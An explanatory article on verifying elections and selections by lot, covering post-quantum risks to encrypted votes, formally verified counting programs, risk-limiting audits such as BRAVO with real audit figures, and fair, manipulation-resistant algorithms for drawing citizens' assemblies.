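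No quantum computer capable of breaking the votes' encryption is publicly known to exist, but an attacker can copy encrypted votes now and find out who voted for what if one is built. Forged proofs are a less urgent worry. The trapdoor of 2019 was a discrete logarithm, so a quantum computer could find one even in properly generated numbers, but the computer would have to exist at the time of the election to change the result.

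The leading candidates to replace ElGamal use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems such as finding a grid point very close to a given position. The United States has standardised two lattice systems, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. ML-KEM could protect votes on their way to the server from eavesdroppers who store them to decrypt later. But neither standard provides the shuffling and joint decryption that an election needs, or the proofs that go with them. Researchers have designed lattice versions of these, which generally use *structured* lattices to keep the ballots and proofs to a manageable size. The repeating patterns in structured lattices make calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

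On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by one of its internal models. According to the news site The Record (December 2026), in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and the fourth describes a new attack. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but far more slowly than the exponential growth designers hope for.

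The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises moving to post-quantum systems. Three days after the publication, the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

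The panel's verdict is only partly reassuring for voting because it covers two particular standards. Lattice voting schemes use other constructions and parameters, so each needs its own analysis before a government adopts it. Designers can use larger parameters or lattices with less structure, but ballots would then take up more space and proofs would need more computing time.

Switching to different encryption later would not protect votes already cast with ElGamal. The remaining defence is to destroy the encrypted votes once the result is final. Basel-Stadt's rulebook, *Hardware und Infrastruktur* (Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt, 2025), covers how officials should handle the equipment after that point. Destroying the votes works only if nobody has kept a copy, and it also removes the evidence that a later investigation would need.

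## Checking a computer's vote count with program proofs and paper samples

An election on paper in a polling station does not need the Swiss system's encryption, because the ballot box already separates voters from their votes. But if a computer counts the ballots, it can miscount them by mistake or because someone has tampered with it. To give the public reason to believe the total, officials can have experts prove mathematically that the counting program is correct, or they can compare its result with a sample of the paper ballots without examining the program.

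### Proving a counting program correct

Programmers usually test a program by running it on examples, which leaves most cases untried, while a proof covers all of them. If 100 voters each rank five candidates, they can fill in their ballots in 120¹⁰⁰ ways, a number with more than 200 digits.

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer states, next to the code, what the code must achieve, and a tool tries to prove that it does so for every permitted input. In *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny*, Büttner, Dießl and colleagues (2025) wrote and verified programs for four voting methods: the Borda count, instant runoff, the single transferable vote for several seats, and score voting, in which voters grade the candidates and the highest total wins.

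The specification for instant runoff requires each ballot to list only real candidates, each at most once. A candidate wins if more than half of the ballots that still list anyone rank that candidate first. If nobody has such a majority, a winner must not be among the candidates with the fewest first places, and must win the election that remains after the program removes those candidates from every ballot. The team proved that the program reports a candidate as the winner only if the candidate meets this definition, and reports no winner only if nobody does.

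The guarantee for the single transferable vote is looser. With 100 votes and three seats, a candidate needs a quota of 26, which at most three candidates can reach. A candidate with 39 votes has 13 too many, so all 39 ballots pass to their next choices at a third of their value. Büttner and colleagues proved that the program fills the right number of seats and that everyone it elects by quota had reached the quota when elected. These two conditions alone would also allow a program that elected nobody by quota and gave the seats to the first three names on the list. The team's program doesn't do that, and they proved further facts about its individual steps, such as the transfer of surplus votes. Still, readers can learn little from the word "verified" unless they see the list of conditions.

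### What the proof leaves out

The proof starts from a list of rankings in the computer's memory, so it does not cover the scanner that produced the list. If the scanner recorded a coffee stain as a vote, the program will count it even though the program has been proved correct.

Büttner and colleagues also built an online voting service around their programs. In one version, hand-written code outside the proof checks that the ballots stay within the specification's limits, and a bug in that code could make the proved part misbehave. When a check fails, the service deletes the election and emails every voter, which is acceptable for a club's election but not for a national one.

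The proof also does not show that the voting machine is running the program the experts examined. In *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, Rivest (2008) wanted any voting system that relies on its software to have both a formal proof and evidence that it is running the right program, but said that the voting systems of the time could not supply that evidence. A machine that someone has tampered with can still display the expected version number.

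The specification may also differ from the law. Suppose that four of ten voters rank A first, three rank B, C, A in that order, and three rank C, B, A. Then B and C tie for the fewest first-choice votes. The specification by Büttner and colleagues eliminates all candidates tied for last, so A wins. If the law instead eliminates one of them by lot, whichever candidate remains inherits three votes and beats A by six to four. Programmers could prove a program correct under either rule, so only someone who compares the specification with the law can tell whether the program follows the right one.

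### Proofs written by AI systems

In 2008 Rivest thought it effectively impossible to prove complex election software correct with the money available. Büttner and colleagues still found the work laborious. Their prover often ran out of time, and they had to spell out obvious facts, such as that a list is equal to the part of it from the first item to the last.

AI systems can now do much of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic (November 2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math released a machine-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math (October 2026) reports in *Formalizing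 the Enormous Theorem* that this took dozens of agents, directed by its staff, 24 days.

A small, trusted program can check every step of a formal proof, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Vote-counting programs are far simpler than either theorem, and writing proofs for them should soon take little work.

The work of deciding what to prove will not shrink as much as the work of proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Any mathematician can check that the formal version means the same. An election law may run to hundreds of clauses and usually has no agreed formal version. An AI system can draft one, but lawyers and officials still have to compare it with the statute, because the proof checker will accept a valid proof about the wrong rule. Writing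 out a law this precisely might still be worthwhile, because it could expose gaps such as a missing rule for ties, much as Axiom Math's project exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. However easy the proof becomes, it would not check the scanner or the installed copy of the program.

### Software independence

Rivest's advice to "verify the election results, not the voting system" is the idea behind software independence, a term introduced in a draft by Rivest and Wack (2006). A voting system is software-independent if a hidden software fault cannot undetectably change the result. The Swiss return codes and proofs were meant to provide this property.

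Rivest tests whether a voting system depends on its software by imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the software with their own. If the attacker could then change the winner without fear of discovery, the system depends on its software. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a second count would repeat whatever the memory holds. People can recount the paper ballots read by a scanner by hand, so a scanner passes.

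Rivest calls a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome without repeating the election. Paper ballots allow this. But every part of the system needs the same scrutiny. If a polling station's only record of who has voted is an electronic list, officials have to trust that list when they check whether there are more ballots than voters.

Paper ballots can confirm a computer's count only if someone examines them, and counting them all by hand takes time. A *risk-limiting audit* reduces the work. Auditors examine randomly chosen ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the highest probability that they stop before a full count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 5 per cent, they correct a wrong result at least 95 per cent of the time. The chance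 that the announced result is wrong may be far smaller than the risk limit, since most results are right to begin with. MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits* notes that people often confuse the two.

### The BRAVO test

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) gives auditors a rule for when to stop checking ballots. They draw ballots at random, read each one by eye, and compare the hypothesis that the reported result is right with the hypothesis that the election was a tie. A tie is the wrong outcome closest to a narrow win, so a test that limits the chance of wrongly confirming the reported winner in a tie also limits it when that candidate lost by any margin.

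Suppose there are two candidates and the reported winner has 55 per cent. A ballot for the winner has a probability of 0.55 if the report is right and 0.5 if there was a tie, so it is 1.1 times as likely under the report. A ballot for the loser is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, times as likely. The auditors start at 1, multiply by 1.1 or 0.9 for each ballot, and stop when they reach 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, write the rule for any reported share *p* and risk limit *α*. The audit ends when *k* of the *n* ballots drawn are for the winner and

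*p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (½)ⁿ ≥ 1/*α*.

If 330 of 600 ballots (55 per cent) are for the winner, the product is 20.2 and the auditors can stop. With 329, the product is 16.5 and they continue.

Auditors who stop when the product reaches 20 have at most a 5 per cent chance of stopping by mistake if the election was a tie. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar. In a tie, each ballot is as likely to add 10 per cent to the money as to take 10 per cent away, so the game is fair. If gamblers who quit at 20 dollars reached that amount in more than one game out of 20, they would leave with more than one dollar on average, which is impossible in a fair game. If the reported winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair, and a mistaken stop is even less likely.

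The same factors show how long an audit should take. If the report is right, the logarithm of the product grows with each ballot by an average of

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050.

The logarithm of the running product has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0. If the winner has 55 per cent of the vote, this takes about 600 ballots, whether the electorate is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. If the winner has 50.5 per cent, the factors are 1.01 and 0.99, and the logarithm grows by an average of only 0.00005 per ballot. The auditors should then expect to draw about 60,000 ballots, a hundred times as many for a tenth of the margin.

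Most contests are not that close. Lindeman and colleagues calculated the expected sample for 255 state-level presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, and the median was 307 ballots. An audit can need more ballots if the winner won by less than the machines reported. With 52 per cent instead of 55, for example, the product tends to shrink and the audit usually ends in a full hand count, which confirms the right winner but wastes labour. Drawing ballots in rounds, as officials prefer, can also increase the number. In an example by Zagórski and colleagues, the evidence was strong enough at the 22nd ballot, but officials who checked only after every 20 ballots would have gone on to 80, because the later ballots temporarily weakened it. Their stopping rule for rounds needs about half as many ballots as BRAVO does when auditors apply BRAVO only at the end of each round.

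### Audits in Georgia and Colorado

In August 2026, seven US states required risk-limiting audits, according to MIT Election Lab. Another 36 required traditional audits, in which officials generally check a fixed share of machines or precincts no matter how close the contest is. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017.

Georgia has expanded its programme the most. In November 2025 officials in all 159 counties audited the election for a seat on the state Public Service Commission, with a risk limit of 5 per cent. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger: PSC Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025) reported that they counted 355 batches of ballots by hand and that 351 matched the machine count exactly. The legislature then widened the requirement. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* gives the new maximum risk limit as 6 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent from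 2028. WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that the state had to audit 20 contests in the November 2026 midterms: five statewide offices, all 14 congressional seats and one more state office drawn at random.

Officials examined 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots in those audits, and 99.98 per cent of the votes they checked matched the reported results (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). Georgia checked far more than BRAVO's 600 ballots partly because it audits whole batches, which averaged 1,750 ballots here, and compares the hand count of each batch with the machine's total. Many older machines can report totals for batches but not for single ballots. The mismatches, about 300 in 1.5 million checks, may not be machine errors, since people also miscount.

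Colorado has found no discrepancy caused by faulty voting equipment since 2017, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026). This is good evidence that its machines count well, but it doesn't show that auditors would catch a machine that miscounted, because they have not had to. To trust that they would, voters have to rely on the mathematics of the audit and on the paper ballots being genuine.

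### When the paper is not enough

If someone swaps the ballots in storage, an honest audit will confirm the result of the swapped ballots. Officials therefore need seals, logs and witnesses from the moment the polls close, and must check these records and seals before the audit starts. Ballots can also be compromised later. In 2020 and 2021, partisan officials in Arizona and elsewhere hired unqualified people to review ballots, which compromised both the ballots and the machines, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026). Counting compromised ballots again does little to establish who won.

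The paper ballots may also be wrong when they are printed. In Georgia, voters make their choices on the screen of a ballot-marking device, which then prints the ballot. Suppose that hacked devices switch 10,000 of a million votes, and that one affected voter in twenty notices and asks for a new ballot. The other 9,500 false ballots go into the box and shift the margin by 19,000 votes, and auditors will find that the paper and the machine count agree. Rivest counted such devices as software-independent only on the assumption that enough voters look at the printout.

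Georgia's election office thinks hand-marking ballots is a greater danger than using touchscreens. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) reports that the office reviewed all 1,111,856 ballot images from the June 2026 runoff and traced every error to a hand-marked ballot. Stray marks and half-filled ovals are a real problem, but a ballot image doesn't show what the voter touched on the screen, so the review could not have detected the switched votes in the example.

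Ranked ballots complicate the test because a wide final margin can depend on a close earlier round. Suppose A has 40,000 first-choice votes, B has 30,010 and C has 29,990. C drops out, all of C's supporters prefer B, and B beats A by 20,000 votes. But if the scanners misread just 11 of C's ballots as B's, B should have dropped out instead, and A wins if enough of B's supporters prefer A to C. Auditors can test simpler claims that together imply the result, but one of those claims here is that B had more first-choice votes than C, a lead of only 20. Proofs and samples work well together in such elections because applying the rule by hand to 100,000 rankings is slow and error-prone. A program proved correct can do the arithmetic while auditors check its input against the paper.

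BRAVO becomes impractical in close races, even with two candidates. Carpenter (2026) reported in *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals* that about 1.119 million people voted in Kansas in November 2026, and that the winner for secretary of state led by 5,600 votes. At that margin of half a percentage point, BRAVO would need to sample roughly 240,000 ballots, and a full hand count might be simpler.

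Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the machine keeps a record of each ballot that they can match to the paper. One misread ballot changes the margin by at most two votes, so if a reported lead of 1 per cent is false, at least 0.5 per cent of the records must be wrong. The chance that *n* random ballots all match their records is then at most 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at 598 ballots.

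| Reported winner's share | Expected ballots with BRAVO | Ballots if every record matches |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 29 |
| 55% | 600 | 59 |
| 52% | 3,700 | 149 |
| 50.5% | 60,000 | 598 |

The second method requires more of the equipment, and auditors need a larger sample if they find errors. Neither method can settle a race decided by a handful of votes. Auditing changed fewer than 100 votes across three statewide contests in Kansas, which is very accurate, but some elections have smaller margins.

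### The German ruling of 2009

On 3 March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the use of voting computers in the 2005 parliamentary election was unconstitutional. About two million people had voted on the machines, which stored votes only in electronic memory. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special knowledge, and it did not accept official testing of the machines as a substitute. The 2005 result stood because there was no sign that the machines had miscounted. The court did not rule out machines that also produce a record voters can check, such as paper.

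A program proof does not meet this standard. It is far more thorough than the official tests, but citizens would still have to take an expert's word for it, and the expert could not tell by looking at a machine which program it was running. The cryptographic proofs behind Swiss internet voting have the same weakness.

A full hand count meets the standard easily, and a risk-limiting audit comes close. Anyone can watch officials draw and read ballots, and can multiply by 1.1 or 0.9 on a pocket calculator. In Georgia, Fulton County's *Notice of Risk Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2026) invited the public to watch the audit of that November's vote. But understanding why the auditors may stop at 20 takes some probability theory, and many voters will doubt that 600 ballots can settle an election with millions. The German court has not had to decide whether the stopping rule is an essential step, because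 Germans count federal elections by hand. The gambling argument uses only school arithmetic, so there is a reasonable case that the audit would pass. The case would be stronger if sceptical voters could also demand a full hand count.

The Australian Capital Territory still uses the kind of machine that the court rejected. About three quarters of its voters use eVACS, a system that records votes electronically and keeps no paper. The territory published the code in March 2024, and *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* (Culnane, Conway and colleagues, 2024) soon reported serious flaws. The system gave each vote a random-looking number and sorted the votes by it, to hide the order in which they were cast. But all the numbers followed from one short starting value, and a home computer could try every possible value in a few minutes. Culnane and colleagues recovered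 the order of almost all the electronic votes from 2020. Anyone who had noted when people voted could have used that order to work out their choices. They also found that the voting terminals never checked whether they were connected to the right server, so an intruder on the polling station's network could have read and changed votes.

The electoral authority released a corrected version in September 2024, a month before the next election, but it does not give voters a way to check the result. The territory publishes the recorded votes, and outsiders who examined them found serious errors in the 2020 count. However, nobody can check that these are the votes people cast, or that the machines ran the published code. Proving the counting program correct would therefore protect the territory mainly against mistakes that outsiders can already find.

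## The lottery that picks citizens' assemblies

Governments now use draws by lot, which political scientists call *sortition* when they select decision-makers, to fill citizens' assemblies. These are panels of ordinary residents who spend several days hearing experts and debating a question before they recommend a policy. Outsiders can judge such a draw only by its procedure, whereas a recount can expose a wrong election result. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) credits two Irish assemblies with leading to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Two Belgian regional parliaments have set up permanent panels.

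### From invitation letters to a panel

Organisers send letters to thousands of randomly chosen residents, because typically only 2 to 5 per cent agree to take part. These volunteers form the *pool*, from which a program draws the panel. Some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more readily than others, so organisers set *quotas*, which are upper and lower limits on the number of panellists with a given trait. For example, a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.

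Even the invitation letters are hard to send out fairly. In Britain and the United States, organisers use postal lists, which under-represent rural areas and households that don't speak English, among others. In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register and has to agree to release names. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) takes its figures from the German assembly on nutrition: 20,000 letters, at most 80 municipalities, and the same chance of receiving a letter for every resident.

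Opinion surveys usually pick municipalities with a probability proportional to their population and contact the same number of people in each, here 250. But some German municipalities have only a handful of residents, and many refuse to let organisers contact more than about a tenth of their population. A village of 1,000 can receive at most 100 letters, so the program has to pick it two and a half times as often as a survey would to give its residents an equal chance. Gölz and colleagues designed several algorithms that do this. The simplest needs at most two more municipalities than the minimum, under a mild assumption about the largest cities.

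### Equal chances against quotas

Suppose 20 women and 80 men volunteer for a panel of ten, and the quotas reserve five seats for each sex. A woman's chance of a seat is 5/20, or 25 per cent, and a man's is 5/80, or 6.25 per cent. If everyone had the same 10 per cent chance, the panel would have two women and eight men on average.

The quotas look fairer when the comparison includes everyone who was invited. Suppose organisers invited 500 women and 500 men, and 20 women and 80 men volunteered. If five women and five men got seats, that is 1 per cent of the invited women and 1 per cent of the invited men. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) takes this wider view, which requires an estimate of how likely each volunteer was to accept the invitation. Later work mostly tries to equalise chances among the volunteers, because organisers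 know who they are.

When quotas cover only one trait, they fix each volunteer's chance of selection, as long as the program treats people in the same group alike. Real assemblies have quotas on four to eight traits at once, such as age, sex, education and region. Many different lotteries can then satisfy the quotas, and a volunteer's chance can vary greatly from one lottery to another. Deciding whether a pool contains any panel that meets the quotas is also NP-complete, so it can be very slow.

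### Greedy selection, Leximin and Nash welfare

Earlier programs filled the panel one person at a time. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Evi Micha give the example of a panel of four that needs two green and two blue members, and also two women and two men. The pool has 9 green and 11 blue volunteers, half of them women. For each group, the program divides the number of seats still to be filled by the number of volunteers left, which gives 2/9 for green, 2/11 for blue, and 2/10 for women and for men. Green has the highest ratio, so the program draws a green volunteer at random. If she is a woman, the ratios become 1/8 for green, 2/11 for blue, 1/9 for women and 2/10 for men, so the program next draws a man.

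This greedy method usually finds a valid panel, but it doesn't try to keep each volunteer's chance of selection from being very low. Flanigan and colleagues ran one such program, Legacy, 10,000 times on data from each of ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had a far lower chance than the quotas made necessary. The volunteers with very low chances tended to have many traits that were over-represented in the pool. Being more willing to volunteer could not make up for this, because their chances were typically over 100 times lower than average. Since 2 to 5 per cent of the public accepts an invitation, even someone certain to accept is at most 50 times as likely to do so as the average person.

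Their replacement, Leximin, starts from the lowest chance. If πᵢ is the chance that volunteer *i* gets a seat, Leximin chooses the lottery that achieves

max minᵢ πᵢ,

and among the lotteries that tie, it picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on. No other lottery that respects the quotas can give the worst-off volunteer better odds.

A pool of a few hundred people has far too many valid panels for a computer to list, so Leximin uses a technique called column generation:

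1. The program finds a few valid panels and computes the fairest lottery over them.
2. It calculates which volunteers' chances most need to rise, and searches for a valid panel that would help them most.
3. It adds that panel to the list and computes the lottery again.
4. When no further panel would improve the result, the lottery is provably the fairest over all valid panels.

This took between one second and 67 minutes on a 2017 laptop. The table shows five of the ten assemblies:

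| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

Legacy did reasonably well in the last assembly because that assembly's quotas were loose. Leximin also benefited many people. In the median assembly, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under Legacy than the lowest chance anyone had under Leximin.

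Nash welfare is a less extreme objective. It maximises the geometric mean of the chances,

(π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)¹ᐟⁿ.

Doubling someone's chance from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as doubling another's from 20 to 40, so low chances matter most but do not override everything else. If every volunteer fits on some valid panel, nobody has a zero chance, because a single zero would make the product of all the chances zero. Column generation can compute this lottery too.

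### Lying on the form

Volunteers report their own traits, including opinions, which organisers cannot check. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with numbers based on a real assembly. A panel of ten is to discuss climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about the climate, so that group gets two seats and the more concerned get eight. Of 100 volunteers, only 4 are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has about an 8 per cent chance of a seat (8/96). If one of them claims to be less concerned, that person joins a group of five with two seats and has a 40 per cent chance. The lie may also take a seat from the less concerned. A volunteer needs no inside knowledge to try this, since anyone can guess that people who care little about the climate rarely volunteer to discuss it.

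No algorithm can remove the temptation to lie, because quotas on a skewed pool force unequal chances of selection, and somebody can then gain by lying about their group. But a larger pool can reduce the gain. With ten times as many volunteers in the example, an honest answer gives an 8/960 (0.8 per cent) chance of selection, and the lie gives a 2/41 (4.9 per cent) chance.

Under Leximin and Nash welfare, a larger pool may not help. Suppose a panel of ten needs five people who are concerned about the climate and five who are not, and five graduates and five non-graduates. The pool of 1,000 consists of 960 concerned graduates, 20 concerned non-graduates, 20 unconcerned graduates and no unconcerned non-graduates. To keep every total at five, the panel must include one unconcerned non-graduate for each concerned graduate. The pool has no unconcerned non-graduates, so none of the 960 concerned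 graduates can be selected.

Now suppose one of the 960 falsely claims to be an unconcerned non-graduate. A valid panel can then include the liar, one honest concerned graduate and four people from each of the two small groups. The other 959 can now be chosen, but only for panels that include the liar. Leximin raises the lowest chances first, so it puts the liar on every panel. The liar's chance goes from zero to 100 per cent, while each of the 959 gets about 0.1 per cent. Nash welfare also puts the liar on every panel, and both methods would still do so with 100,000 volunteers in the same proportions.

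Flanigan and colleagues proved more generally that there are arbitrarily large pools in which one liar can gain a selection probability of 1 under either objective. A coalition of *c* liars that is smaller than half the panel can take *c* seats for its own group. The theorem assumes that liars know everyone's traits and how the algorithm works, and that they can claim anything without penalty. It also covers a simplified version of the algorithms, which meets the quotas on average but may miss them slightly on a particular panel.

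The theorem shows only that such pools exist, but the results on eight real pools were also bad. The team enlarged each pool by copying it until there were at least 100 volunteers per seat. Under Leximin and Nash welfare, a person could still gain a great deal by misreporting one trait. The crude strategy of claiming the most under-represented answer to every question also worked well, and it requires no access to the algorithm, only a sense of who doesn't volunteer.

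Both objectives fail because they ignore how high the highest chance gets. Flanigan and colleagues therefore studied objectives that penalise high chances. With *k* seats and *n* volunteers, the average chance is *k*/*n*, and these algorithms minimise

Σᵢ |πᵢ − *k*/*n*|ᵖ

for some number *p* greater than 1. The most that a liar can gain is then of the order of *k*/*n*¹⁻¹ᐟᵖ. For *p* = 2, a pool four times as large halves this bound. As *p* grows, the bound approaches *k*/*n*, so that four times the pool cuts it to a quarter, and in the worst case no algorithm of this kind can do better. The proof assumes that some combinations of traits each make up a fixed share of the pool and could fill the panel on their own. It allows coalitions as large as a fixed fraction of the pool.

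A serious drawback is that, in each of the eight pools, both *p* = 2 and the limit of very large *p* gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected. This brings back the exclusion that Leximin was designed to end.

### A compromise between too much and too little

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed an objective called Goldilocks that controls both ends. It minimises

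max(π)/avg(π) + *γ* · avg(π)/min(π),

where *γ* sets how much the lowest chance matters compared with the highest. They mostly used *γ* = 1. In the pool of 20 women and 80 men, the highest chance is 2.5 times the average and the average is 1.6 times the lowest, so the score is 4.1.

They proved that if *c* people lie together, none of them can raise their chance of selection by more than the order of √*c*/*n*, while everyone keeps a chance of at least the order of 1/(√*c* · *n*). These bounds require every combination of traits in the pool to have many members. They cannot hold for a pool like the invented one above, where 960 people have no chance when everyone answers honestly. In real data, Goldilocks did better than the bounds guarantee. The lowest chance it gave anyone was nearly as high as under Leximin, and the highest was nearly as low as the quotas allowed. Column generation can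 compute Goldilocks, and organisers have used a smoothed version in real assemblies.

### Choosing evenly among all valid panels

Column generation leaves something to accident. Many different lotteries give every volunteer the same chance, and the program settles on one that uses only a few panels. Two people may then always serve together, or never, for no reason that anyone chose. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead make the draw as random as the quotas allow. If λ(P) is the probability of drawing panel P, their MaxEntropy algorithm maximises the entropy

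H(λ) = −Σ λ(P) log λ(P).

When the quotas are the only constraint, a simple lottery can make every valid panel equally likely. It draws *k* volunteers at random, keeps them if they meet all the quotas, and otherwise draws again. If 20 women and 80 men volunteer, about 373 billion panels of ten have five of each. That is roughly one in 46 of all possible panels, so a program would soon find one. With 20 or 30 quotas, it might never finish.

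MaxEntropy speeds this up by counting valid panels. It goes through the pool one person at a time, keeping track of how many seats each group has filled. It includes each person with a probability equal to the share of valid panels that contain them, given the choices so far. The number of cases to track grows quickly with each quota, so the program counts with as many quotas as the computer's memory allows and enforces the rest by redrawing any panel that breaks them. It produced a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real pools, and the other eight had unusually many quotas.

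MaxEntropy does not guarantee anything about individual chances of selection. In the 47 pools where all four algorithms could be compared, the lowest chance averaged 8.0 per cent under Leximin, 7.7 under Goldilocks, 3.4 under MaxEntropy and 2.1 under Legacy. In at least half of these pools, somebody was practically certain of a seat under all four, probably because the quotas left no alternative. Changing the algorithm's objective cannot lower that person's chance, but looser quotas or more volunteers might.

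De Azevedo and Gölz also proved that the gain from lying under MaxEntropy shrinks at the best possible rate as the pool grows, on assumptions like those of the earlier theorem. But a good rate can still mean a large gain in a pool of realistic size. These are the liar's chances in the invented climate pool, if it keeps its proportions as it grows:

| Objective | 1,000 volunteers | 10,000 volunteers | 100,000 volunteers |
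|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin or Nash welfare | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MaxEntropy | 99% | 86% | 38% |
| Goldilocks | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 24% | 2.5% | 0.25% |

MaxEntropy does badly here because most valid panels include the liar, who can be combined with any of 959 people. Most real pools have fewer than 2,000 volunteers, so Goldilocks looks safer for an assembly where people have strong reasons to lie.

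A variant called FairMaxEntropy lets organisers keep the chances of selection that Leximin or Goldilocks gives each volunteer and randomise everything else. It gives each volunteer a weight and draws each panel with a probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. To set the weights, it repeatedly draws many trial panels, raising the weights of people who appear too rarely and lowering the weights of people who appear too often. With Leximin's chances, this worked for 48 of the 86 pools, though some runs hit the time limit before reaching their targets. The panels had about 10 per cent more distinct combinations of traits than those from column generation.

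### Drawing the panel in public

All these programs run out of sight, so an organiser could hand-pick a panel and call it random. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, describe a remedy that organisers tried in Michigan in 2020. The program prepares 1,000 valid panels, with repeats allowed, and numbers them from 000 to 999. The organisers publish the list without names, then draw the three digits with lottery machines in front of an audience. A volunteer who appears on 63 of the panels can count them and see that their chance is 6.3 per cent, without knowing any probability theory.

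Rounding each panel's probability to a whole number of thousandths loses some precision. If the ideal lottery gives a panel a probability of 3.27 per cent, it might get 32 or 33 of the 1,000 numbers. Flanigan and colleagues proved that with *m* numbers and *k* seats, there is always a way to round that changes nobody's chance by more than *k*/*m*. For 30 seats and 1,000 numbers that is 3 percentage points, which would be a serious loss to someone with a 5 per cent chance. The loss was close to zero in all 11 real pools they tried, and Baharav and Flanigan found the same for Goldilocks' highest and lowest chances.

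MaxEntropy fits this format less well because it spreads the probability over billions of panels, and the list can hold only a sample of them. For a pool of 1,000 people, a list of 10,000 panels keeps everyone's displayed chance of selection within 2.5 percentage points of the true one, with 99 per cent confidence. With a list of 1,000 panels, the margin is 7.8 points.

A public lottery gives a good check on the final draw, which no longer depends on software. Anyone can also check whether the chances are reasonably equal by counting from the list. But the audience cannot tell whether the organisers sent the letters at random, or whether all the volunteers on the anonymous list exist. They also cannot tell from equal chances alone whether somebody arranged the panels so that certain people always sat together.

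These tools are already widely used. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had selected more than 40 panels with Leximin, and groups in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium had adopted it. Organisers can run it with an open-source program or on the website Panelot, where de Azevedo and Gölz are adding MaxEntropy. Some organisers still used greedy programs in 2024, according to Baharav and Flanigan.

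### When panellists drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some panellists never turn up. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. A panel that met its quotas when drawn may therefore miss them by the first meeting, usually because it has too few people from the groups the quotas were meant to bring in.

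Organisers often keep alternates ready, and some select a whole second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues' program chooses a smaller set of alternates. It uses data from past assemblies to estimate each panellist's risk of dropping out, simulates 300 possible sets of dropouts, and selects the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the program was given the true risks, a set of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having the entire remaining pool on call.

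In reality, nobody knows the true risks. In tests on actual dropouts from three US assemblies, no method did best every time, and the estimated risks were accurate for only one assembly. For the other two, a version that assumed the same risk for everyone did better than the one that used the estimates. Both versions still usually beat the methods that imitate current practice, so organisers without good data could benefit too.

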